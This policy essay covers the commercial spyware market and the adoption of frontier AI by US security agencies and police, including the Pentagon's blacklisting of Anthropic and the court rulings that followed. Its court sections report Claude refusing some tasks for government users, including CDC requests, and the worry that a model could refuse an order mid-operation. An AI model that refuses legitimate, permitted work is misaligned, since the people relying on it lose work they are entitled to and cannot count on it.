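The industry still seems to have grown. Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2025) covers 561 entities in 46 countries, though part of the increase over the first edition comes from a search for older entities which that edition had missed. Schneier's *Surveying the Global Spyware Market* highlights twenty new American investors in 2024, compared with twelve in the entire first edition. Vendors also change their names, structures and home countries (Sherman, Roberts and Graham, 2025), which helps them get around a blacklist of named companies.

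### WhatsApp v. NSO

WhatsApp sued NSO in October 2019 for using WhatsApp's servers to target about 1,400 people. NSO claimed that it shared the immunity of the governments it worked for. A trial judge rejected this claim in 2020, and an appeals court rejected it in 2021, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable in December 2024. In May 2025, a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 for its losses and about $167 million in punitive damages. Hamilton ruled the punitive damages excessive and cut them to nine times the award for losses, or about $4 million (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). She also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users again.

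The injunction worried NSO more than the damages did. The company told the court that complying would require it to destroy code and could put it out of business, according to CyberScoop's *NSO Group argues WhatsApp injunction threatens existence, future U.S. government work*. It also argued that the order would keep Pegasus from the FBI, which had once bought a license. MLex's *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction against installing Pegaus spyware* (2025) reports that Hamilton refused to suspend the order during the appeal. The Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026) explains that NSO is challenging the liability ruling, the damages and the injunction.

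Enforcing the injunction has proved hard. In June 2026 WhatsApp's owner, Meta, accused NSO of new attempts to trick users into opening malicious links (The Straits Times, *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO*, 2026). A Meta investigator said that 23 accounts matched patterns from earlier NSO testing, but Meta withheld the details because they could help spyware companies avoid detection. In October Hamilton declined to hold NSO in contempt, finding that Meta had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting its evidence (Smalley, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, 2026). Apple had dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 because of the same risk in disclosing evidence.

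The case did more than most controls because the company that sued could afford six years of litigation and had records of the attacks on its own servers. But the injunction protects only the users of one app from one vendor.

### ICE and Paragon

In September 2024 ICE signed a $2 million contract with Paragon's American subsidiary. The Biden administration suspended the contract within weeks to check whether it complied with the executive order. The Trump administration revived it in August 2025. By then an American private equity firm had bought Paragon and merged it with REDLattice, a cybersecurity company.

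Paragon had promoted itself as an ethical vendor, but early in 2025 WhatsApp found that someone had used Paragon's Graphite spyware against about 90 people in several countries, including journalists. Paragon later said it had ended its contract with Italy's intelligence agencies because they would not let it help find out whether they had targeted a journalist. A vendor can cut off a customer in this way only after the damage is done, and only if it learns what happened.

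On April 1, 2026, ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, told members of Congress in a letter that he had approved a spyware tool for use against fentanyl traffickers and foreign terrorist organizations. He did not name the tool but certified that it complied with the order. Rep. Summer Lee's office objected that the department had supplied none of the documents lawmakers had requested. In CyberScoop (2026), Cooper Quintin of EFF warned that the letter could allow ICE to hack phones under administrative subpoenas, which no judge approves.

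Homeland Security then said that ICE had "no relationship" with Paragon or its new owner. Wyoming Public Media's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026) reports that, according to procurement records, the contract closed on January 20. But the department would not say whether ICE could still use Graphite through another company. 404 Media sued for the contract and received a copy with nearly everything blacked out. The Senate's homeland security committee released a July letter in which Senator Gary Peters complained that ICE had not properly answered requests dating from December 2025 (HSGAC, 2026). He asked how often ICE had used Graphite on Americans and under what legal authority. The executive order delayed the purchase for ten months, but it did not make ICE explain to Congress or the public how it uses spyware.

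### NSO's new owners and the position in 2026

NSO announced in late 2025 that American investors had acquired it, and named David Friedman, a former ambassador and ally of President Trump, as its chairman. It wants American government customers and is lobbying in Washington. The Trump administration turned down an earlier request to remove NSO from the blacklist, but in December 2025 it lifted sanctions on three people connected with Intellexa. Two months later, a Greek court convicted one of them over the use of Predator in Greece.

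Customers have kept using Pegasus. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) concludes with high confidence that Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a supporter of Serbia's student protests, was hacked with it in 2026. *EU urged to act after Pegasus hit its spyware inquiry* (Popa, 2026) describes the hacking of a member of the European Parliament's spyware committee while the committee was investigating Pegasus. *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* (Paganini, 2026) reports that victims in Europe face years of litigation and get few answers because governments cite national security.

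Poland has gone further than most countries in prosecuting the use of spyware. In December 2026 its prosecutors announced charges against nine people over the use of Pegasus under the previous government. Prime Minister Donald Tusk, one of the targets, said NSO had "full access" to what Polish agencies collected (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). The company denies that it can see what its customers collect. Amnesty's study of the company's internal documents found that NSO runs the servers that deliver Pegasus and monitors its customers' systems. This doesn't establish that NSO reads the stolen messages, but without an independent audit its customers can't verify the company's denial.

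## Security agencies take up frontier AI, 2023–2026

Spyware spread from a few intelligence agencies to many other buyers. Frontier AI has mostly spread in the opposite direction, with companies selling it to the public before security agencies took it up.

| Model family | Public release | Documented security use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | March 2023 | May 2024, on a top-secret network |
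| Anthropic's Claude | March 2023 | 2024, at intelligence and defense agencies |
| Google's Gemini | December 2023 | December 2025, on a Pentagon-wide platform |
| Anthropic's Mythos | Selected organizations only in April 2026 | April 2026, reportedly at the NSA |

Mythos is the main exception, though companies received it alongside the agencies. An agency could have a secret model of its own, but there is no public evidence of one that matched the companies' best models. It is also hard to find a large-model tool that a security agency had first and local police got later. Police have mostly bought theirs from companies that already sold them cameras and databases.

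### Public models on classified networks

The CIA began with an assistant for reading public information. Bloomberg reported in September 2023 that the agency was building a ChatGPT-style tool, and by May 2024 thousands of analysts across the intelligence agencies were using it, according to the Associated Press. The tool, called Osiris, summarized public or commercially available material and answered follow-up questions. The CIA's technology chief said Osiris used models from several companies, but he would not name them or say whether the agency was using anything similar on secret material.

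That same month Microsoft made GPT-4 available to intelligence agencies on a network cut off from the internet. On such a network, the agency runs its own copy of a finished model. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot read what the Pentagon types into Claude and cannot change or shut down a copy it has delivered. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before using.

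American intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon's security service cleared Anthropic to support top-secret projects.

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a platform for its roughly three million military and civilian staff and contractors, with Google's Gemini as the first model.

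### The dispute over two uses

Anthropic's usage terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could pick a target and fire without a human decision. Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or see how the Pentagon was using Claude, so it relied on the Pentagon to keep to its contract.

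In fall 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

The difference between the two positions is large for surveillance, because a model could make the records that agencies already buy from data brokers without a warrant much more revealing by combining them. Anthropic argued that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address." Its objection to autonomous weapons was more practical, since it did not think Claude could do the job reliably yet.

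The two sides also clashed over the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the raid. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who ran the negotiations, wrote that the episode made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

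Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but gave Anthropic three days to accept the new language. If it refused, he said he would either label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

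Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3, under two laws. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The dispute concerned military uses, but the ban affected civilian agencies too. The Treasury removed Claude from its systems, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended it, and Homeland Security's leaders ordered it blocked with firewalls.

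### What other laboratories accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. AI companies had been loosening their public rules for two years. OpenAI removed its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. In February 2025, Google dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. According to press reports in February 2026, xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work.

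OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The agreement allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, though OpenAI said it also opposed mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The excerpts OpenAI published relied mostly on existing law and Pentagon policy to prevent those uses. In an internal memo, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater."

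A few days later, after public criticism, OpenAI said it had added a clause prohibiting intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. It also said the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement to use its models. The new clause closely resembles one of the two limits that had just led the Pentagon to blacklist Anthropic. But OpenAI did not publish the whole contract, and the word "intentional" could still allow analysts to collect Americans' data incidentally, as they do under Section 702.

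### The NSA and Mythos

On April 7, 2026, about a month after the designation, Anthropic announced a program to use its new model, Mythos, for cyber defense. Because Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, the company gave it to only about 40 organizations, 12 of which it named. Axios reported in *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) that the White House was discussing the use of Mythos across the government. Amodei met the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary on April 17, and both sides called the meeting productive.

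Two days later Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that the NSA was already using Mythos, although the agency belongs to the department that had blacklisted Anthropic. The NSA's British counterparts said openly that they had access through Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic has since stated in court evidence that it gave Mythos to "government partners."

Axios reported on April 21 that CISA, which helps protect civilian networks, did not have the model, though Anthropic had briefed the agency. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the White House turned down Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access. Officials worried about security and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve everyone. This episode comes closest to fitting the idea that security agencies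 get frontier AI first, because the government was helping to decide who else could have a model that one of its spy agencies was reportedly using.

The evidence on what the NSA did with Mythos is thinner. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, gives a second-hand account that the agency used it to attack foreign networks and had about six Anthropic engineers working inside the agency. If the account is right, skilled staff moved from a company into an intelligence agency, the reverse of the move made by the Israeli and American intelligence veterans who joined the spyware companies.

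The best on-record evidence is Senator Mark Warner's account of a test. Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had described a later version, Mythos 5, getting into almost all of the agency's cyber systems within hours (Chomsky, in *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models*). This was a controlled exercise on the NSA's own systems and doesn't show that the agency used Mythos to spy on anyone.

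On June 12 the government restricted access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, its general-purpose version. Parts of the NSA then lost access to Mythos 5, according to two unnamed people cited in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Later that month Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, but his department did not disclose how many partners there were or how it chose them, GovConWire reported. It is unclear whether the partners included the parts of the NSA that had lost access.

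### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts because Congress assigned cases under the 2018 law to the federal appeals court in Washington. The two courts reached opposite results.

| | California district court, August 27 | Washington appeals court, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defense procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
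| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Late notice to Anthropic | Unlawful | Lawful, or harmless |
| Result | Designation struck down; wider bans blocked | Exclusion from Pentagon supply chain upheld |

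In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael. In the memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the government backed away from that claim once it was clear that Anthropic had no access to deployed models. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining complaint was that it could no longer trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's statements to the press. Lin thought the Pentagon's continued contract talks and the government's interest in Mythos were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. She ruled that the government had retaliated against protected speech.

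In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049, the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that he read "manipulate" to mean skillfully control and "deny" to mean decline to allow. On that reading, Anthropic's good intentions were irrelevant, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The lack of a remote switch also mattered little, because the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude and Anthropic would shape each one in training.

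Katsas also rejected the retaliation claim. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in July 2025, kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January, and acted only when the talks failed. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes this part of the opinion at length. The timing is decent evidence that the contract started the dispute, but it does not explain why the Pentagon went beyond ending the contract.

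Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In the statute, "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function," so she took it to cover only deliberate subversion by deceptive means. In her view, the law did not apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Because she thought the law did not authorize the designation, she did not address the free speech claim.

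The government's strongest argument concerns future versions of Claude. Testers might not find every situation in which a new model would refuse an order, and the model could refuse one during a battle. The commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, though Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this and nobody suspected malice. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon, argued that a company cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations" (AFPI).

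Anthropic's best argument is that the Pentagon had milder options. The 2018 law requires a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. At the May hearing, the company's lawyer said the Pentagon could deal with doubts about its own tests through its procurement of new Claude models, without "jumping to a never-before-used blacklisting authority," Courthouse News reported. The majority answered that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. That is a fair point about convenience, but Anthropic's argument seems stronger. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but the same is true of the models the Pentagon was buying from Anthropic's competitors.

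The ruling makes it riskier for a vendor to refuse particular uses of its product. Amazon and Microsoft faced no comparable penalty when they stopped selling facial recognition to police in 2020. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, worries that the majority's definition could cover ordinary license terms.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic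 PBC v. United States Department of War*).

### Immigration agents and local police

The Department of Homeland Security began testing large language models in 2024, including one to help investigators search and summarize case reports. Its 2025 AI inventory lists a Palantir system that ICE has used since May of that year to summarize and translate tips from the public. The system uses commercial language models that ICE did not train on its own data. Summaries save agents time, but one that omits a caller's doubts or gets a name wrong may lead an agent to pursue the wrong person. ICE has not published error rates for the system.

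Agents can also use a public chatbot without their agency procuring it. In November 2025 Judge Sara Ellis, who was hearing a case about the use of force against protesters in Chicago, described body-camera video of an immigration agent asking ChatGPT to write a report from one short sentence and several images. Ellis thought using ChatGPT might explain why some agents' reports did not match the video.

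The best-known language-model tool used by local police is Draft One, released in April 2024 by Axon, which makes Tasers and many police body cameras. It transcribes the audio from an officer's camera and uses an OpenAI model to turn the transcript into a draft report, which the officer is supposed to correct, fill in the gaps in and sign. An Oklahoma City sergeant told the Associated Press that it produced in eight seconds a report that would have taken him 30 to 45 minutes. But a randomized trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, found that officers with the software finished their reports no faster.

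A police report can determine whether prosecutors bring charges, and it helps an officer remember events at trial. The Electronic Frontier Foundation found in 2025 that Draft One, an AI report-writing program, did not keep its original draft, so a defense lawyer could not tell which sentences the software had written. In 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police not to send them reports written with AI. In Heber City, Utah, a test report included a statement that an officer had turned into a frog. The error occurred because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background.

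Other products search data and images. Flock Safety, which sells license plate cameras, lets police search for pictures of a vehicle by describing it in plain words. An officer no longer needs a plate number to look for someone, and can search for a bumper sticker or a ladder on the vehicle's roof.

A company called Massive Blue sold AI characters to police for chatting with suspects online. In April 2025, 404 Media and *Wired* reported that Pinal County, Arizona, had paid $360,000 for the product from a state grant to fight human trafficking. The county had not reported any arrests from using the product. The company's marketing material also included a character for talking to college protesters.

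None of these police products has a documented origin in a security agency. The closest case is Palantir, which supplies intelligence agencies, ICE and some police forces, but a shared vendor does not prove that police received a tool developed for classified work. Nobody publishes a national count of police departments that use language models, and departments can get a language model as an added feature in an existing camera contract.

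## Which lessons transfer to frontier AI

Surveillance used to take a lot of labor, which limited how many people an agency could watch. During the Vietnam War, the Army had about 1,500 agents working on a program that kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security. Language models weaken that limit because they can read what an agency has collected and pick out the parts a person should see.

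### What it costs to follow people and read their messages

In *United States v. Jones* (2012), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the police had conducted a search when they attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito wrote separately that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) put prices on that practical protection, using an estimate of $50 an hour for an FBI agent and excluding the price of equipment.

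| Way of following a suspect for 28 days | Cost per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars | $275 | $184,800 |
| Cell-site simulator in a car with two agents | $105 | $70,560 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone locations from a carrier | $0.04–$4.17 | $30–$2,800 |

Bankston and Soltani proposed that a new technique should be considered to violate a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the old one. GPS tracking clearly meets this test. A cell-site simulator does not, even though it also collects data on bystanders, so cost is only a rough guide to how intrusive a tool is. Bankston and Soltani admit that the tenfold threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

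Their figures cover collecting location data but not reviewing it, and language models mainly reduce the cost of review. Suppose an agency wants to read 150,000 messages, about the number of telegrams NSA analysts reviewed each month near the end of SHAMROCK. Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of a word.

| | Model | Human analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 200 words per message | 40 million tokens | 48 seconds each, at 250 words a minute |
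| Instructions | 300 tokens per message, 45 million in all | None |
| Recording a judgment | 50 tokens per message, 7.5 million in all | 12 seconds each |
| Price | $5 per million tokens read, $25 per million written | $50 an hour |
| Total | About $610 | $125,000, for 2,500 hours |

The model is about 200 times cheaper than the analyst. This estimate assumes prices in line with list prices for large models in late 2025, but even at ten times those prices, the model would be about 20 times cheaper. The analyst's wage is Bankston and Soltani's figure from 2014, so it is probably too low. The estimate leaves out the cost of secure computers and the engineers who run them.

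A person also has to check the messages the model flags. If it flags 1 percent of them, checking costs $1,250, twice as much as running the model, and the whole process is 67 times cheaper than human reading. If it flags 10 percent, the process is just under 10 times cheaper. Checking soon becomes the main expense, so an agency that wants to save money has a reason to skip it.

Where falling costs have removed a practical limit on surveillance, the law could set a numerical one. *Search and Seizure Budgets* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2023) proposes capping the number of searches and seizures that police may carry out in a given period. Such a cap would be harder to apply to an AI model, because one instruction can cover every message in a database. The law would have to count the people or messages affected.

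### Why rules on collection may miss analysis

Many American intelligence rules take effect when an agency collects information. Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, governs much of the surveillance that FISA does not cover. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) explains that under the order's implementing guidelines, an agency generally "collects" information by receiving it, and must then limit how it keeps, searches and shares that information. If the agency later gets a better model, it can learn far more from the same records without collecting anything new.

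Rules on searches help, but they mostly assume that a person types in a name. An FBI agent might instead ask a model to summarize the concerns of everyone who wrote to a foreign company, which could reveal a lot about Americans without the agent naming any of them or running a US-person query.

Intelligence agencies may already have tools that can do this. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a *Texas Law Review* note, examines partly redacted records of new CIA and NSA methods for automatically processing Section 702 data. The redactions hide the technology, so its educated guess is that the methods resemble a search engine with a language model. Such a search engine can find messages by their meaning, even when the messages share no words with the query.

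Patel (2026) argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that this use of language models erodes the protections Americans have under Section 702. Senator Ron Wyden asked several AI companies whether agencies could use their products to analyze bulk data on Americans, and he told the Senate that none denied it (Wyden, 2026, *Wyden Warns of AI-Powered Surveillance and Calls for Reforms to FISA*). Their answers are weak evidence of actual use, because a company that sells a general-purpose model could hardly deny that the model can read records.

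Interim guidance from November 2024 lets intelligence agencies buy a commercial model without treating its training data as information they have collected. But if they train a model on Americans' information, they must follow the usual rules for searching, keeping and sharing it. Feldman argues that these rules make no sense for a trained model, which contains adjusted numbers instead of records that someone could delete. Cautious agencies will therefore rely on commercial models, which are harder to inspect. Feldman would exempt models with verifiable privacy protections. That seems reasonable, but the tests of those protections would need to be good because models sometimes repeat passages from their training data. The exemption would not settle how agencies may use a model to search stored messages, since that requires no training on them.

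### How frontier AI differs from earlier tools

A cell-site simulator finds phones and does little else, so a city council can ask what the police want it for. A department that buys a language model to summarize reports can also use it to profile protesters by typing a different instruction. Surveillance uses therefore spread more easily and are harder to control, because a new use no longer requires a new purchase or login. Guariglia (2026) told Congress in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia* that narrow models, such as those built only to find security flaws, pose less risk to privacy. An agency could get part of that benefit by restricting which databases a general model can access.

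Frontier AI has few suppliers, which should make control easier. The FBI could monitor sales of StingRays to police because it had an agreement with one manufacturer. But AI companies compete for government work, so a buyer can replace a company that refuses. Just Security reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon made agreements with eight companies to run their models on classified networks. One contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* worries about the opposite danger, "capture by a few firms."

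Vendors can update a model or cut off a customer remotely only if the customer uses the vendor's own computers. A police department on a commercial cloud service may get new abilities overnight under an old contract, which speeds the technology's spread. The vendor can also log the department's use and end the service. Anthropic had no such power over the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks. Vendor control is therefore weakest at the agencies with the most sensitive data. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, is meant to remove what is left of that control. It requires security agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that personnel depend on or change it significantly without government approval.

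Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. According to Feldman, Scale AI trained Meta's Llama on military doctrine and other material to make Defense Llama, which is in use on classified networks. Publishing the weights makes a model much easier to spread and much harder to control. Like Henry's fingerprint classification or the NSA's stolen hacking tools, published weights stay in circulation whatever their creator later decides.

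Errors are also harder to trace with frontier AI. A face search produces a list of candidates, and a defense lawyer who obtains it can see who else resembled the suspect. A model's summary doesn't list what it left out, and nobody can fully explain why the model chose one detail over another. This makes the tools harder to control, and may help them spread because buyers notice fewer mistakes. Keeping the instructions, source records and first draft would still let a reviewer find many errors.

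### Existing rules and their exemptions

| Rule | What it requires | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 national security memorandum, NSM-25 | Its framework banned some uses, such as tracking people solely for exercising constitutional rights, and required risk checks for others | Trump rescinded it in June 2026 |
| NSPM-11, 2026 | Faster adoption; no "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" | Adds no limit on surveillance that is already lawful |
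| White House budget office memorandum M-25-21, 2025 | Testing and impact assessments for "high-impact" AI | Exempts national security systems |
| Defense Department Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Human judgment over the use of force | Covers weapons, not surveillance |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Bans some AI uses and regulates others | Excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes |
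| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | AI use consistent with human rights and democracy | Excludes national defense; members need not apply it to national security |

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) justifies replacing the 2024 memorandum by calling it outdated and blaming it for "ideological mandates" and dependence on single vendors. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, complains that the new memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. On surveillance, EPIC has the better argument, because a ban on unlawful surveillance does little about purchased data if the agencies' lawyers think the purchases are legal.

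NSPM-11 also cancels guidance associated with the 2024 memorandum without listing it, so it is unclear whether the interim guidance of November 2024 is still in force. NSPM-11 gave officials 90 days to write a policy for AI in national security systems and let them decide how closely it should follow the budget office's civilian rules. Such a policy could narrow the exemption, but the civilian rules are not a strong model, because they did not prevent Mobile Fortify from being put on agents' phones before its tests were finished.

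Congress has mostly left the details to the Pentagon. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the 2026 defense act. Many speed up adoption, and others tell the department to write its own standards. The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026) points out that the administration's March 2026 plan for national AI legislation never mentions the Fourth Amendment.

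The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used only for national security. If an intelligence agency gives such a system to ordinary police, the exclusion no longer applies and the Act's rules for police do. American law has no equivalent rule for such transfers.

### The main proposals

The broadest surveillance bill before Congress would require officials to get a warrant or FISA court order before reading Americans' messages found by searching intelligence data. Agencies could still run the search and see whom a person had contacted, according to the Office of Senator Lee's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026). The bill has exceptions for emergencies, consent and cyber defense. It also covers automated searches and would require a record of which employee caused each one. The nearest precedent is *Riley v. California* (2014), which requires police to get a warrant to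 search a phone they have lawfully seized. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) explains that a trial judge relied on *Riley* in the 2025 ruling against the FBI's searches.

Opponents fear the bill would cause delay. A stronger objection is that agents often search at the start of an investigation to find out whether a suspicion has any basis, when they may not yet have probable cause. The emergency exception would not cover a slow investigation of a possible spy. On the other side, Wyden told the Senate that the FBI's searches about people such as journalists and elected officials had more than tripled in the first year of the Trump administration, and that the bureau would not explain why. The bill may not cover some AI analysis, because it defines a query as using terms to retrieve information. An agency could argue that a model sorting every incoming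 message is not making a query.

The same bill would bar federal law enforcement agencies from buying personal data about Americans and people in the United States, with some exceptions. State and local police would have to report many of their purchases. The closest precedent is the purchase ban the House passed in 2024. EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* treats purchases as a way around the 2015 limits on bulk collection. Critics can fairly object that advertisers and foreign governments could still buy what the FBI could not. The bill also lets agencies buy a mixed dataset if they cannot reasonably remove Americans' data from it, and brokers might respond by selling more mixed datasets.

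Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* would limit analysis directly. It would bar the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, from using AI to monitor or profile people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis." The rule would apply wherever the data came from, so it would cover purchased records. It resembles FISA's rule against targeting Americans solely for activities that the First Amendment protects. Slotkin said the Senate's draft defense bill included AI limits, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) was still urging Congress to add them. The House and Senate were negotiating the final defense bill in mid-November.

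BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans* reports that the Pentagon says its guidelines already prohibit mass surveillance with AI. If so, a statute would restrict the Pentagon little more than it already is, but would prevent a later defense secretary from quietly withdrawing the rule. A better objection to Slotkin's bill is that it includes no penalty, court review or right to sue. It also leaves out the FBI and ICE, which are more likely than the Pentagon to act on what they learn about someone in the United States.

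Another bipartisan Senate bill would set reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for the Pentagon's large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The best precedent for public reporting is the Wiretap Report, though prosecutors still fail to file some of their data. Deciding what to count may be a harder problem than secrecy, the usual objection, because one instruction to a model could involve one message or a million. A useful report would give the number of Americans whose records the model processed and the number whose records a person then looked at.

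Agencies could also let outside testers with security clearances examine AI systems on classified networks and publish a summary. The federal face recognition tests show how useful a hidden set of test cases can be, and the privacy oversight board's 2014 report shows what outsiders can learn from classified files. The weak point is the testers' independence, since a president who dislikes their findings may be able to remove them. Trump removed three of the board's members. Under NSPM-11, the defense secretary, acting through the NSA's director, and the director of national intelligence propose the testing methods, so the agencies largely design the tests of their own systems.

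When federal agencies give local police AI tools, access or grant money, they could require a public vote, a published policy and disclosure to defendants. The FBI's StingRay agreements show that police will accept federal conditions to get a tool, although those conditions required secrecy. But police mostly buy AI directly from companies, so these conditions would reach only part of the market. State laws and local ordinances would have to cover the rest.

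### The case against new limits

Supporters of rapid adoption argue that rivals will not wait. NSPM-11 accuses America's competitors of using military and intelligence AI with little regard for oversight or civil liberties, and orders agencies to close the gap between the models they have and those the public can use. A slow agency might miss an attack or fail to fix a flaw that another country's model has found. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that the government says more than 60 percent of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702.

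This is a strong argument against delaying foreign intelligence work, but a much weaker one against the main proposals, which mostly concern people in the United States. The 60 percent figure measures the value of the whole program, not of searches for Americans. In 2023 the oversight board found that agencies had not shown those searches to be nearly as valuable as the program overall.

A second argument is that an elected government's decisions should override vendors' terms. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a company can change its terms when it gets new owners or needs a contract. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work before they depend on it. These points are persuasive, and they are a good reason not to make companies the main protection against surveillance. But Congress is also elected, so the principle supports Slotkin's bill at least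 as well as it supports letting the Pentagon use AI for anything current law permits.

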